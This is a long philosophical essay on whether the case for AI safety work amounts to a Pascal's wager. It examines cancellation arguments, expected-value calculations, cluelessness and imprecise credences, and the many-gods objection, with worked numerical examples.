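*AI risk is not a Pascal's wager*, an essay on the blog Thing of Things, gives some absurd scenarios. Perhaps human extinction would be good because it would let ecstatically happy and virtuous crabs evolve. Or perhaps the most important thing you will ever do is make a stranger late home from work, so that he and his wife conceive a different child, who grows up to be the wisest person in history. Neither seems likely, but nobody can be confident that the chance of either is below one in a sextillion (10²¹). Someone who acts on chances that small has to consider both.

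If the argument is sound, it exposes a fault in the method but doesn't show that AI safety work is useless, since there may be a better argument for the same work. A critic who relies on the crab scenario because nobody should take it seriously can't also use it to cancel the benefits of AI safety work, unless an AI catastrophe is equally far-fetched. Showing that would take an argument about AI, which the crab scenario doesn't provide.

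### A formula for the net benefit

All three arguments are easier to assess with the quantities written out. The net expected value of a piece of AI safety work is

*V*(*q*₁*d*₁ − *q*₂*d*₂) − *c*

where:

- *V* is the stakes, meaning how much would be lost in the catastrophe
- *q*₁ is the credence that the work lowers the risk, and *d*₁ is the amount by which it would lower it
- *q*₂ is the credence that the work raises the risk, and *d*₂ is the amount by which it would raise it
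- *c* is what the same resources would achieve elsewhere

The credences *q*₁ and *q*₂ need not add up to 1. The remainder is the credence that the work makes no difference, and it adds nothing to the total. The part before "− *c*" is the gross result, which is the good the work does before any comparison with an alternative.

Suppose that a catastrophe would kill all 8 billion people now alive, leaving aside future generations. A project might lower or raise the chance of this by one in a million. If it were certain to lower the chance, the expected benefit would be 8,000 lives (8 billion divided by a million). If the credence that it helps is 0.5, the expected benefit is 4,000 lives. The table holds that benefit fixed and varies the harm. The last column subtracts 1,000 lives, assuming the same money would save that many if spent on something else.

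| Credence that the project raises the risk (*q*₂) | Size of the increase (*d*₂) | Gross result, in lives | Net result when *c* is 1,000 lives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 4,000 | 3,000 |
| 0.25 | one in a million | 2,000 | 1,000 |
| 0.4 | one in a million | 800 | −200 |
| 0.5 | one in a million | 0 | −1,000 |
| 0.25 | two in a million | 0 | −1,000 |

The cancellation argument is the claim that *q*₁*d*₁ equals *q*₂*d*₂. The fourth row is the simplest case, in which the project is as likely to hurt as to help and would change the risk by the same amount either way. The last row shows that the credences don't have to be equal. If the project would do twice as much harm when it backfires as good when it works, a credence of 0.25 in harm is enough to cancel a credence of 0.5 in help. People who argue about whether safety work is "more likely than not" to help are therefore leaving out how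 much it would help or hurt.

The competition argument is about *c*. In the third row, the project is more likely to help than to hurt and saves 800 lives in expectation, but the alternative saves 1,000, so the money should go there. A critic can therefore argue against funding a project without showing that its expected benefits and harms cancel completely. With these figures, the project beats the alternative only if *q*₂ is below 0.375.

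The proves-too-much argument is about whether anyone should multiply the numbers at all when *V* is enormous and the chance of making a difference is minute, so it doesn't change any of them. Whether it applies to AI safety work depends on how small that chance is, and therefore also depends partly on *q*₁ and *d*₁.

### What the critic has to supply

A critic who describes a way that AI safety work might cause a disaster has shown that *q*₂, the credence in harm, is greater than zero. That alone does very little to weaken the case. If *q*₂ is one in a thousand and the harm would be as large as the benefit, the project's expected value falls from 4,000 lives to 3,992. To cancel the benefit at that credence, the project would have to raise the risk by one in 2,000 when it backfired, which is 500 times as much as it would lower the risk when it worked. Such projects may exist, but someone has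 to identify them and explain why they would do so much damage. Showing that harm is possible would be enough only if the stakes were infinite.

Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne argue in *AI Safety* that under certain assumptions safety measures do more harm than good. If AI will fail eventually whatever people do, measures that postpone the failure give the system time to become more powerful, so it does more damage when it fails. These assumptions may be false, but they are specific enough to dispute, and anyone who accepts them has a reason to give *q*₂*d*₂ a high value.

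In 2023 the research organization Rethink Priorities released a software tool that compares spending on global health, animal welfare and reducing existential risk. Users enter a range of possible values for each quantity they are unsure about, and the tool draws from those ranges 150,000 times, calculating a result for each draw. In many draws, the project to reduce existential risk makes no difference, because no catastrophe was coming or because the project fails to stop one. In some draws it prevents human extinction, and in others it causes it.

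The tool's placeholder settings for a very large project on AI misalignment, meaning AI that pursues goals its makers did not intend, give a 97.3% chance of no effect. If there is an effect, it is good 70% of the time and bad 30% of the time, and the harm is 30% as large as the benefit would have been. In the formula, this makes *q*₁ about 0.019 and *q*₂ about 0.008, so backfiring removes roughly 13% of the expected benefit. These settings are guesses that users can change, but they show that a project can be nearly half as likely to backfire as to succeed and still keep most of its expected benefit.

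When the tool allows for a long future, the average result of 150,000 draws swings between positive and negative from one run to the next. A few draws with vast future populations dominate the average, and 150,000 draws are too few to capture them reliably, so the swings reflect sampling error rather than cancellation. Rethink Priorities reports that the average settles after billions of draws. The swings do show that nobody can predict whether a particular project will turn out well, but that doesn't determine whether it is worth trying.

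Rethink Priorities also points out that the tool draws each quantity independently, although some of them may be connected. If safety projects were more likely to backfire in futures where humanity would have spread quickly through space, the harm would fall on the most valuable futures, and the expected value of the work could be massively negative. The formula above makes a similar simplification by using the same *V* for benefits and harms. In the table row where *q*₂ is 0.4, suppose that 12 billion lives are at stake if the project backfires and 8 billion if it works. The expected harm rises from 3,200 lives to 4,800, and a gross gain of 800 lives becomes a loss of 800. Rethink Priorities doesn't claim that any such connection exists. A critic who thinks there is one would have to argue for it, just as with the other numbers.

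### What the advocate has to supply

An advocate should give the same kind of estimate for *q*₁*d*₁, and the most common reply to comparisons with Pascal doesn't provide one. *AI risk is not a Pascal's wager* reports that people who work in AI safety, when asked how likely humanity is to go extinct in the next decade, gave answers such as 10%, 20%, 50% and even 99%. None of them justified their work by multiplying a one-in-a-sextillion chance by septillions of future lives. The essay's own estimate is about 1%, roughly the proportion of people who have red hair. It concludes that worrying about AI isn't Pascalian, because people reason about chances of this size all the time.

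This is a good answer to anyone who thinks the catastrophe itself is absurdly improbable. But the formula needs the amount by which a piece of work would change the probability of catastrophe, not the probability itself. *AI safety can be a Pascal's mugging even if p(doom) is high*, by the philosopher Elliott Thornley (2026), makes this point with a story. ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability of an AI catastrophe.) At the end of time, God will flip a coin and send everyone to heaven if it lands heads and to hell if it lands tails. A stranger in a dark alley offers to make it land heads in exchange for your wallet. You object that this sounds like a Pascal's mugging, and he replies that it can't be, because the chance of hell is 50%. That is no reason to hand over the wallet, because the chance that paying him will prevent hell is still tiny.

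Thornley thinks AI safety work passes this test. He thinks almost anyone is within about four steps of a president or the head of an AI company through a chain of acquaintances, so an individual's chance of averting disaster is far better than the stranger's. He may be right, but he gives no figure. Such connections make it more plausible that a person's work will matter, but the work may not help, because the same connections could pass on bad advice as well as good.

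If 10,000 people working on AI safety together lowered the risk of catastrophe by one percentage point, each would account for an average reduction of one in a million, the figure in the example. If the risk was 10% to begin with, each person would have removed a hundred-thousandth of it. The average may overstate what the next person would add, because earlier recruits may already have taken the most useful jobs. Still, one in a million is far larger than one in a sextillion, and people fasten their seat belts for short drives on which the chance of a fatal crash is smaller than one in a million. If estimates of this size are roughly right, the first premise of the proves-too-much argument is false, because the case for AI safety work doesn't need a rule that covers every chance, however small.

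Advocates also argue from uncertainty. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio writes in *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously* that because nobody has good arguments for dismissing the danger, rational decision-making under uncertainty leads to the precautionary principle. Uncertainty is a good reason not to set the risk at zero, but it also makes the right remedy harder to identify, as Turner and Hartzell pointed out. It therefore can't by itself make *q*₁*d*₁ larger than *q*₂*d*₂.

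There is also reason to expect estimates of *q*₁*d*₁ to be too high. The essayist who collected the extinction figures describes the optimizer's curse, in which someone who compares many options and picks the one that looks best will tend to have overestimated its value. The less certain the estimates, the larger the likely error. A person who chooses the most promising of twenty speculative safety projects should therefore expect it to do less good than estimated. The same correction applies to speculative alternatives, such as an untested way to prevent a different catastrophe, so it favors AI's rivals only when the evidence for them is firmer.

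In 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, a podcast interview recorded in July 2025, the host, Rob Wiblin, and Karnofsky, who works at the AI company Anthropic, discussed how large the gap between *q*₁ and *q*₂ is. Wiblin asked whether a concrete safety project is about 60% likely to be good or closer to 51%. Karnofsky replied that there was somewhat more clarity than ten years earlier, but not a lot. He thought anyone who feels confident of improving the next several billion years is wrong. Wiblin suggested that 51/49 was realistic over such a span, and that 60/40 was fair for some work, such as improving security, if people judged it by its results over 20 to 50 years. Karnofsky largely agreed that the odds improve as the scope shrinks. He added that people who want to do good on a small scale, with little danger of doing harm, should perhaps work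 on farm animal welfare or global poverty.

These odds apply only if the work has an effect, and Wiblin thought that almost all of it will have none. Suppose first that a project is certain to raise or lower the risk to 8 billion lives by one in a million. If the odds that it lowers the risk are 60/40, it saves 1,600 lives on average, more than an alternative that saves 1,000. At 51/49, it saves only 160. If just one project in a hundred has any effect, the averages fall to 16 and 1.6, both less than the alternative saves.

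Counting future generations changes the result again. With Bostrom's figure of 10¹⁶ future lives, odds of 51/49 and one chance in a hundred of mattering, the project is worth 2 million lives. At odds of 49/51, it would lose 2 million. The larger stake makes a very small lead in the odds valuable, as Duncan found with rival gods, but Karnofsky and Wiblin were least sure of having a lead over the longest spans. Someone who can't tell 51/49 from 49/51 may hold an imprecise credence, which is a range of probabilities instead of a single number. With stakes this large, the expected result across that range can vary from a huge gain to a huge loss.

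## Whether opposite possibilities cancel out

The third premise of the cancellation argument is that AI safety work is as likely to raise the risk of catastrophe as to lower it, and by the same amount. Critics rarely offer evidence for this premise. They usually argue that because nobody knows which effect the work will have, the two deserve equal credence. Some turn this idea into a test, saying that people should leave a disaster out of a decision if an act and its opposite could each cause it.

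### Equal credence for lack of a reason

This reasoning relies on the principle of indifference, which says that a person who has no more reason to believe one possibility than another should give both the same credence. If somebody is about to flip a coin and you know nothing else about it, not even whether it is fair, your credence in heads should be ½, because any other figure would be arbitrary.

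The principle of indifference can give different results depending on how a person lists the possibilities. Hilary Greaves, in *Cluelessness* (2016), describes a shelf on which every book has a cover of a single color. Somebody is about to take one down, and you have no evidence about whether it will be red. The principle seems to give ½ to "red" and ½ to "not red". You also have no evidence about which color it will be, so if you list ten possible colors, "red" gets only 1/10, which contradicts the first answer.

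The same maneuver is possible with AI safety work. If the possibilities are "raises the risk" and "lowers the risk", and each is given equal probability, harm gets ½. If harm is split into "raises the risk by speeding up AI" and "raises the risk by making people overconfident", there are three possibilities and harm gets ⅔. If the benefit is split in two instead, harm gets ⅓. A critic who reaches even odds this way has based them only on a choice of how to list the possibilities.

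Greaves adds that the problem is common with quantities that vary continuously, since people can often measure these in several natural ways. Suppose you know only that a square's sides are at most 2 meters long. If you spread your credence evenly over the possible lengths, there is a ½ chance that the sides are shorter than 1 meter. If you spread it evenly over the possible areas, which go up to 4 square meters, the chance is ¼. The amount by which a project changes a risk also varies continuously.

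Many philosophers have therefore abandoned the principle, but Greaves thinks they go too far. To draw conclusions from a medical trial, a researcher needs prior credences, and the standard choice is a flat distribution that favors no result. Anyone who always refused to reason this way would have no grounds for following a doctor's advice. She concludes that some restricted version of the principle is true, though nobody yet knows how to state it. Elinor Mason, in *Consequentialism and the Principle of Indifference* (2004), concedes that nobody can defend the principle independently, but argues that giving it up would mean giving up practical rationality.

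### Far-off effects that do balance

In 2000 the philosopher James Lenman used the weakness of the principle to attack consequentialism, the view that the rightness of an act depends on its consequences. Those consequences continue long after anyone can foresee them. *Maximal cluelessness* (Mogensen 2019) retells the story of Johann Kühberger, a cathedral musician in Passau. According to his successor, Kühberger said he had once saved a boy from drowning in the Danube, and that the boy was Adolf Hitler. Lenman argued that people have no idea what the long-term results of their acts will be, so they have no idea what reasons consequentialism gives them, and a moral theory has to provide some guidance. Philosophers use the term cluelessness for having no idea whether the total effects of an act are good or bad.

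Greaves rejects the philosopher J. J. C. Smart's view that the remote effects of an action fade like the ripples a stone makes on a pond. She imagines stopping on her way home to help an old lady across the road. Both women will then be in slightly different places for the rest of the day and will delay other people by a few seconds. Some of those people will conceive a child that day, and even a few seconds' delay almost certainly changes which sperm fertilizes the egg. A different child is then born, and everything that child does is a consequence of the decision to stop.

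The good and bad effects don't cancel out either. If you toss a coin repeatedly, taking one step forward for heads and one step back for tails, you will on average be about 8 steps from where you started after 100 tosses and about 80 steps away after 10,000. Greaves uses the mathematics of this random walk to argue that the combined effect of many unconnected consequences tends to grow with their number. So whether stopping for the old lady turns out well or badly almost certainly depends on things that nobody could have foreseen.

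Expected value is different because it depends on what a person can reasonably believe at the time. For every story in which helping the old lady leads to a murderous dictator in the 22nd century, there is a matching story in which leaving her to cross alone leads to him. Greaves argues that a reasonable person must give the two stories equal credence. The far-off effects then add nothing to the expected value of either choice, so the small benefit to the old lady determines which is better. The principle of indifference works here because the possibilities come in matching pairs, so the book-color problem doesn't arise. *Consequentialism and Cluelessness*, a reply to Lenman that shares his paper's title, similarly concludes that high stakes nobody can foresee don't undermine ordinary judgments of expected value.

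Cancellation is sometimes a good argument. A commenter on Yudkowsky's 2007 post about Pascal's mugging gave the example of typing "QWERTYUIOP", which might, for all anyone knows, cause enormous suffering in some world outside our own. It might equally well prevent such suffering, so nobody has a reason to avoid those keys. The commenter argued that paying the mugger and refusing to pay him cancel in the same way. Another commenter replied that the mugger had said what he would do, and people keep their word more often than chance would predict. A third pointed out that a being with magic powers might not behave like ordinary people, and that an ordinary person who makes such a claim for money is lying. They disagreed about how strong the mugger's words are as evidence, but his words do connect the act to the outcome, and nothing similar connects a keyboard to another world.

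### A tiny imbalance

Once any evidence favors one outcome over its opposite, their probabilities are unlikely to match exactly, and with large enough stakes a slight mismatch matters. Yudkowsky made this point in the 2007 post. He thought Pascal's original wager was easy to dismiss, because the infinite rewards of rival gods can be said to cancel. His mugger demands five dollars and threatens to kill a finite number of people, but one far too large to write out. If the probabilities for and against paying did not cancel exactly, "tiny differentials" between them would control the decision. He worried about building an AI that calculated this way, since it would lack the human instinct to laugh the mugger off.

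Suppose that 10¹⁶ future lives are at stake, as Bostrom estimates, and that a project is slightly more likely to lower the risk of extinction than to raise it. If the net reduction is one in a trillion (10⁻¹²), the project saves 10,000 lives on average. For the two effects to balance to within ten lives, the increase and reduction in risk would have to match to within one in a quadrillion (10⁻¹⁵). Such a close match between unrelated sets of causes would be an extraordinary coincidence.

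*Where Does Pascal's Wager Fail?*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, applies the point to religion. It disputes both of Michael Vassar's grounds for exact cancellation. He had argued that Christianity and its opposite start with equal probability because they are about equally complicated, and that the probabilities stay equal because nothing people observe is connected to either one. One common way of assigning starting probabilities gives lower ones to hypotheses that take more information to describe. Describing a god who punishes Christians takes a description of Christianity plus a little more, so that hypothesis starts with a lower probability. The fact that billions of people believe in the Christian God is also evidence, since it would be surprising if that were exactly as likely under a god who wants people to believe in him as under one who wants to fool them.

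Yudkowsky's *The Pascal's Wager Fallacy Fallacy* (2009) objects that people cry "Pascal's wager" whenever somebody mentions a large payoff, assuming without checking that the argument shares the wager's flaws. In Yudkowsky's view, those flaws were the tiny probability and the equally large payoffs on the other side, not the size of the payoff. His example was cryonics, the freezing of the dead in the hope that future technology will revive them. He thought that it had a reasonable chance of working, and that the opposite possibilities, such as waking up in a dystopia where nobody is allowed to die, were too exotic to counterbalance it.

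Some readers thought he had dismissed the opposite scenario too quickly. One wrote that even if the bad outcome was less probable, it might be much more extreme, which also affects its expected value. Another, Yvain, put the chance of being unable to die after revival at about 50%, and thought an endless life in a bad world was both more probable and more extreme than the utopia.

One commenter in the thread objected to Yudkowsky's claim about opposite payoffs because the probabilities "almost certainly won't wind up exactly balancing". This commenter thought a better reason to ignore Pascal was that thinking about Christianity takes time away from more probable gambles. A commenter called Pablo replied that the objection assumes people's probabilities are always precise. If someone's beliefs are vague, showing that two probabilities aren't exactly equal doesn't show that one is higher.

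The researcher Carl Shulman replied to Pablo that an ideal reasoner with unlimited computing power and all of a person's sensory evidence would not find the probabilities exactly balanced, even if the person can't tell them apart. Further study would therefore be infinitely valuable where the stakes are infinite, because it might reveal which side is more probable. Shulman added that several smart people had studied the question and come away with unbalanced estimates, so the idea that study would leave the probabilities balanced looked to him like a rationalization.

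Another commenter, Nick, asked whether Christianity and "anti-Christianity", its mirror image, would cancel out even if Christianity and Islam might not. Shulman told him to think about the minds that might have evolved in the universe and the worlds they might simulate. If such beings ran simulations and rewarded people inside them for their religion, there is no reason to expect them to reward and punish Christians equally often. Nick conceded the point. He had been comparing how complicated the two religions were to describe, without considering who might act on them.

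Shulman argues persuasively against exact balance, which defeats the simplest form of the cancellation argument. But his ideal reasoner can establish only that one side outweighs the other, and an advocate of AI safety work needs to know which. If the imbalance of one in a trillion runs the other way, the project that saved 10,000 lives on average instead causes 10,000 deaths on average. Pablo's comment is therefore a bigger problem for the advocate than the claim that the two sides are equal.

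### Reasons on both sides

Greaves raises a similar problem. Opposite possibilities cancel out in what she calls simple cluelessness, because each story about an act's unforeseen effects has an equally plausible opposite. In complex cluelessness, by contrast, a person has some reasons to think an act's unforeseen effects will tend to be better than those of the alternative and other reasons to think they will tend to be worse, and it is unclear how to weigh these reasons against one another.

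Her main example is a gift to the Against Malaria Foundation, a charity that distributes insecticide-treated bed nets. The estimates that put it near the top of charity rankings count the deaths of young children that the nets prevent. They leave out the later effects on population, which may matter far more. The children who survive may have children of their own, but parents may also have fewer children when they expect all of them to live. There are serious arguments on each side about whether a larger population would be good. The political scientist Emily Clough has also worried that foreign-funded health services weaken citizens' demands on their own governments.

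The two stories about the old lady are the same apart from a word, but the argument that the world has too many people gives different reasons from the argument that it has too few. Greaves says that no plausible principle requires equal credence in a claim and its denial whenever the arguments are inconclusive. AI safety work resembles the bed nets much more than the old lady, because the arguments that it helps are mostly about what researchers can learn, and the arguments that it harms are mostly about how companies and governments will respond. A critic therefore can't infer even odds from the existence of arguments on both sides, and an advocate can't treat the harms as random noise.

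Not everyone accepts Greaves's distinction. *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* (2019) argues that it fails and that cluelessness is a bigger problem than she believes.

### A range that includes zero

An imprecise credence is one way to represent a person in this position. It is like a committee whose members each have a precise credence in every proposition, all compatible with the evidence. The person believes only what every member agrees on.

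Suppose the project that might raise or lower the risk to 8 billion lives by one in a million has an even chance of making no difference. If it does make one, the committee's credences that the effect will be harmful run from 0.4 to 0.6. At 0.4 the project saves 800 lives on average, and at 0.6 it causes 800 deaths on average. In the formula, *q*₁ falls from 0.3 to 0.2 across this range while *q*₂ rises from 0.2 to 0.3.

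Now suppose the project has a by-product that will certainly save 10 lives. The range shifts to between 810 lives saved and 790 lost, so the committee is still divided. If the credence in harm had been exactly 0.5, the project would have been worth nothing without the by-product, and the 10 lives would have been a clear reason to go ahead. Cancellation therefore differs in practice from cluelessness, because lesser considerations settle the choice when opposites cancel, while even a certain benefit may not settle it when the credences are imprecise.

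Greaves draws the same contrast with Buridan's ass, the donkey in a philosophical story that starves between two equally good options because it has no reason to prefer one. People who know that two options are equally good pick one without unease, but people considering giving away a large share of their income often feel a great deal of unease, and some give less or nothing because they are not confident that it will help.

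A clueless person could choose by any of several rules. Under one, an option is permissible unless every member of the committee ranks some alternative higher, so a person may either fund the project or refuse. A stricter rule forbids an option if even one member prefers an alternative, so both funding the project and refusing are forbidden. Greaves tentatively prefers a third approach, on which it is indeterminate whether either option is permissible. She thinks it best explains the discomfort, since people must make a definite choice without definite facts about what they may do.

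Mogensen applies the most permissive of these, which decision theorists call the maximality rule, to a choice between charities. The Make-A-Wish Foundation grants wishes to children with critical illnesses, at an average cost of about $7,500 per wish. In 2018 the charity evaluator GiveWell estimated that the Against Malaria Foundation saves a young child's life for about $4,500, so giving to the Against Malaria Foundation looks clearly better.

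Mogensen argues that a donor who cares equally about everyone's welfare, however far in the future, need not prefer funding bed nets to funding Make-A-Wish. The nets affect population growth, the environment and the pace of invention, all of which might slightly change the chance of human extinction. With as many future lives at stake as Bostrom estimates, even a minute change would outweigh every life the nets save directly, and nobody knows whether the change is up or down. Mogensen therefore thinks that some reasonable probabilities favor Make-A-Wish, so under the maximality rule the donor need not prefer either charity.

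Mogensen extends the doubt to work on the far future, such as warning people about the dangers of AI. He argues that aiming directly at reducing extinction risk doesn't exempt this work from the problem, because there is no good evidence that it succeeds. Its results would appear over periods too long to observe, so donors have to rely on intuitive guesses, which have a poor record in fields where people can check them.

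Mogensen's case is weakest on how wide the range should be. He admits he can't prove that a reasonable person's credences must spread far enough to include some that favor Make-A-Wish, and he relies on a strong intuition that they do. In the AI example, an imprecise credence is an obstacle to deciding only if its range includes values on both sides of 0.5. If the credence in harm ran from 0.3 to 0.45, the project would save between 400 and 1,600 lives on average, and every member of the committee would support it. Evidence about AI could move the range or narrow it.

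### Consequences that nobody has thought of

Anthony DiGiovanni's *Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness* (2025) gives a reason to expect wide ranges almost everywhere. Many possible futures have not occurred to anybody, a situation he calls unawareness. Calculating an expected value requires a list of outcomes, and here the list is missing some that could matter more than those on it.

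DiGiovanni defines an "unawareness-inclusive expected value" that tries to account for possibilities nobody has imagined. He concludes that people can't use it to rank strategies for improving the world impartially, because there are too few constraints on how to model those possibilities. He also distrusts intuitions that one strategy is better overall, since an intuition can't account precisely for factors a person doesn't know about. In *Should you go with your best guess?*, he argues that people may have no reason to think most interventions are good, bad or exactly neutral in expectation for the far future.

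One natural objection is that unimagined effects should cancel out, as the effects do in the old lady example, since nobody has a reason to connect them with one act rather than its alternative. DiGiovanni answers that people have repeatedly discovered considerations that reversed their verdict on a strategy. If that keeps happening, the considerations they have not yet discovered may also point systematically one way. A past reversal is some evidence that the present verdict is fragile, but whether the verdict is better than chance depends on how often new considerations reverse a verdict and how often they confirm it. People may also remember reversals better than confirmations.

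*Cluelessness* (DiGiovanni, 2026) restates the argument in separate steps and asks critics to attack it. One target is the step from the claim that people shouldn't assign exact expected values to the claim that they shouldn't even form a best guess about which act is better. The literature on imprecise credences supports the first claim well, but the second much less. Critics also ask how coarse a person's understanding has to be before a best guess becomes worthless. DiGiovanni agrees that the line is hard to place, but thinks our understanding is too coarse for impartial judgments about the whole future. Others doubt that impartiality requires comparing acts by all their consequences.

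DiGiovanni does not conclude that altruists should do nothing, because if acting and refraining cannot be compared, refraining has no special status. In October 2025 he published *Resolving radical cluelessness with metanormative bracketing*, which proposes a way to act despite the problem.

### Whether people must settle on one number

The most direct reply is that a rational person must have precise credences. Greaves considers a sceptic who holds this view and thinks people should settle on a credence however they can, calculate the expected value, and act on it. Two people with the same evidence might settle on different credences, but on this view neither would be clueless or have a rational basis for feeling uncomfortable.

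The philosopher Adam Elga gave the best-known argument for precise credences, and Mogensen takes it seriously. Suppose somebody offers you two bets, one after the other, on the same uncertain event. Bet A pays you $15 if the event doesn't happen and costs you $10 if it does. Bet B pays you $15 if the event happens and costs you $10 if it doesn't. If you accept both, you will certainly gain $5. But if your credence in the event ranges from 0.3 to 0.7, the expected value of each bet alone ranges from −$2.50 to +$7.50, so the maximality rule lets you decline Bet A and then Bet B, giving up the certain $5.

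A defender of imprecise credences can say that people should judge the two decisions as a single plan. Someone who knows that both bets are coming should accept both, because doing so beats declining both whatever the probability. Mogensen notes that this view requires accepting that a series of choices can be irrational even when each choice in it is rational. Another rule, choosing the option whose lowest expected value is highest, avoids the difficulty, but he considers it far too pessimistic, and it can require a person to pay to avoid free information. He finds no rule better than maximality overall.

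Even if Elga is right that people must choose a precise probability, this helps the advocate less than it seems to, because having to choose a number doesn't make it more trustworthy. With 10¹⁶ lives at stake, moving from odds of 51/49 to 49/51 turns a huge expected gain into an equally large loss, and nobody can justify a figure that precisely.

Lewis (2023), in *Complex cluelessness as credal fragility*, agrees with Greaves that unknown consequences are unlikely to cancel neatly and probably matter more than the known ones. But he treats the problem as one of fragile credences, which new evidence could easily change. A person can then have a best guess and also admit that it is a poor one. This seems a more natural description of someone who leans slightly toward funding a project but would not be surprised to change their mind. It also suggests looking for more evidence as the next step.

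### Studying the question first

*Where Does Pascal's Wager Fail?* makes the same suggestion about religion. Someone who is unsure which religion to choose could postpone committing and spend considerable effort on research, which the stakes make extraordinarily valuable. Similarly, a funder who can't tell whether a safety project would help or harm might first pay for a study of that question.

The invented project shows when this works. In the table, the funder goes ahead only if a study finds that the project would help. The study is harmless, and it has the stated probability of being right whether the project is good or bad. The figures are the average number of lives saved compared with doing nothing.

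| | Credence in harm 0.4 | Credence in harm 0.5 | Credence in harm 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go ahead without a study | 800 | 0 | −800 |
| Go ahead only if a study that is right 55% of the time approves | 600 | 200 | −200 |
| Go ahead only if a study that is right 70% of the time approves | 1,200 | 800 | 400 |

A study that is right 70% of the time turns a choice that divides the committee into one that every member supports. The weaker study doesn't, because the most pessimistic members are 60% confident in their view, and a study has to be right more often than that to change their choice. So Shulman's point about further study also applies to imprecise credences, but only if research can provide fairly reliable evidence about the direction of the effect.

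Studies also take time, and the catastrophe may arrive first, just as Pascal's undecided reader may die before choosing a religion. A study may also do harm itself. Research into whether an AI safety technique could backfire, for example, might teach people how to misuse it. DiGiovanni's argument applies to research too, since nobody is aware of all its consequences. But anyone who thinks that studying whether a project helps or harms is exactly as uncertain as the project itself has to explain why learning more would be so hazardous.

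Mogensen's doubt about evidence is the more serious limit. Nobody can run a trial that measures whether a project saved humanity a century later. Researchers can study nearer effects, such as whether a technique makes today's AI systems easier to control or whether a policy changes what companies do. These findings give some evidence about whether a project helps or harms, but they don't settle its effect on the whole future.

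### The same argument against ordinary charity

If complex cluelessness is a reason not to put AI safety first, it is also a reason not to put anything else first on impartial grounds. Mogensen's main example is malaria nets, one of the best-measured charitable interventions. Greaves finds the same kind of conflict between hard-to-weigh reasons in governments' decisions about war or taxes, and in people's decisions about which degree to take, whether to have children and whether to give up caffeine. Few people feel paralyzed by these decisions, which she takes as a sign that the anxiety about charity is either excessive or caused by something other than this conflict.

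Some critics go further and say the argument leads to an absurd conclusion. If far-off effects leave a donor free to choose Make-A-Wish over malaria nets, they may also leave the donor free to choose a "For Malaria Foundation" that spreads the disease. Donors surely aren't free to do that, so one of the argument's assumptions must be wrong. This is a strong reply, although it doesn't identify the faulty assumption. Mogensen is inclined to believe that the usual rankings of charities are correct, but says he has trouble finding a decision theory that supports them without understating how uncertain people are.

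The reply limits what a critic of AI safety work can claim. A critic who would rather fund malaria nets because the effects of safety work are unknowable can't also count the nets' unknowable effects as zero. But the critic could set aside every effect the committee disagrees about, for both causes, and compare what remains. The case for nets would still include the children they save in the next few years. Less would remain of the case for AI safety work, because the committee also disagrees about whether it helps or harms people alive today. An advocate who relies on the comparison with charity still has to show that safety work is more likely to protect those people than to endanger them.

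## Which speculative scenarios have to be counted

The cancellation argument depends on which scenarios people count. If they may count any disaster, a critic can always think of one that AI safety work would cause, and an advocate can always answer with one that it would prevent. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson describes the same problem in disputes over nanotechnology in *Great Uncertainty About Small Things* (2005). He calls an argument a "mere possibility argument" if it recommends or rejects an act only because the act can lead to some result. People can construct an unlimited number of these, since almost any action could start a social conflict that ends in war.

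Hansson doesn't think people should ignore all speculative scenarios. Suppose a visitor to an arms factory picks up a newly finished pistol and puts it to his head, meaning to pull the trigger for fun, and somebody warns him it might be loaded. There is no reason to believe it is, but he should still put it down, because doing so is easy and very unlikely to hurt anyone. AI safety work costs money and might backfire, so its advocates need more than a bare possibility to justify it.

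Advocates of prioritizing AI risk also need a fair rule for excluding rival scenarios. If they ignore a scenario because somebody invented it, or because nothing like it has ever happened, a critic can ask why the same rule doesn't exclude an AI catastrophe. Pascal's defenders face the same problem with invented gods and have proposed several rules.

### Options with a tradition behind them

Many defenders of the wager refuse to consider gods whom nobody worships. Oppy invented infinitely many scenarios with such gods, one for each positive whole number, in which exactly that many gods exist and reward only people who believe in exactly that number. According to his paper *Pascal's Wager Is A Possible Bet (But Not A Very Good One)*, Harmon Holcomb complained that neither believers nor nonbelievers take these gods seriously.

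The philosopher Jeff Jordan gave the best-known version of the rule, which Pasternack (2012) explains in *The Many Gods Objection to Pascal's Wager*. Jordan ignores any god who lacks "the backing of a living tradition". He thinks people can ignore invented gods just as they ignore the possibility that a tossed coin will land on its edge or stay in the air. His reason is that generations of thinkers have examined the established religions, and nobody has done this for invented gods.

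Saka (2001), in *Pascal's Wager and the Many Gods Objection*, rejects the rule that only established religions count. An invented option is still possible, and its recent invention doesn't show that it is false. In the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pascal's Wager about God*, Saka finds it hard to tell the rule apart from emotional prejudice. He adds that real traditions can undermine the wager too. According to one atheistic form of Buddhism, people attain nirvana only by clearing their minds of thoughts and desires, including belief in God. The rule would therefore still admit something close to the opposite god.

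Some defenders answer that the wager was sound for Pascal's own readers because their only options were Catholicism and unbelief. Saka replies that the French of the 1600s knew of Islam from the Crusades, paganism from the Renaissance and the Americas, and Protestantism from several wars of religion.

Pasternack, who defends the wager, doubts that a belief's survival for centuries is good evidence that it is true. Thomas Aquinas may have been as intelligent as Isaac Newton, but Newton knew about inertia, which undermines Aquinas's argument that motion requires a first mover. People also believed for many centuries that demons spread disease.

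The rule works even less well for catastrophes. No new technology has been debated for generations, so a rule that required this would have excluded nuclear war in 1945. A rule that required only that somebody sincerely fears the scenario would exclude too little, because people have sincerely feared all sorts of things. Duncan objects more generally that if you have any evidence for a claim, you can't rationally declare that it is not a live option for you and set its probability at zero. A weak tradition is at best a reason to assign a low probability.

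### Simpler hypotheses

William Lycan and George Schlesinger compared choosing a god to choosing a scientific theory. Many theories can fit the same observations, and scientists usually prefer a simple one. A god who is simply perfect seems to need less description than Pasternack's example of a god who sends people to heaven for wearing purple slippers indoors, so perhaps the slipper god deserves less credence.

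In *Betting on God* (1999), Bradley Armour-Garb argues that this strategy fails, though he thinks the many-gods problem has another solution. Saka lists him among those who think the wager at least favors believing in some god, and objects that they overlook the opposite god. Saka also criticizes Schlesinger's appeal to the principle of sufficient reason, which says that everything has an explanation. Somebody who accepts a version strong enough to lead to a particular god probably believes in that god already and doesn't need the wager, while somebody who rejects the principle has no reason to think belief in God more probable than atheistic Buddhism. Saka thinks the appeal to simplicity has similar problems.

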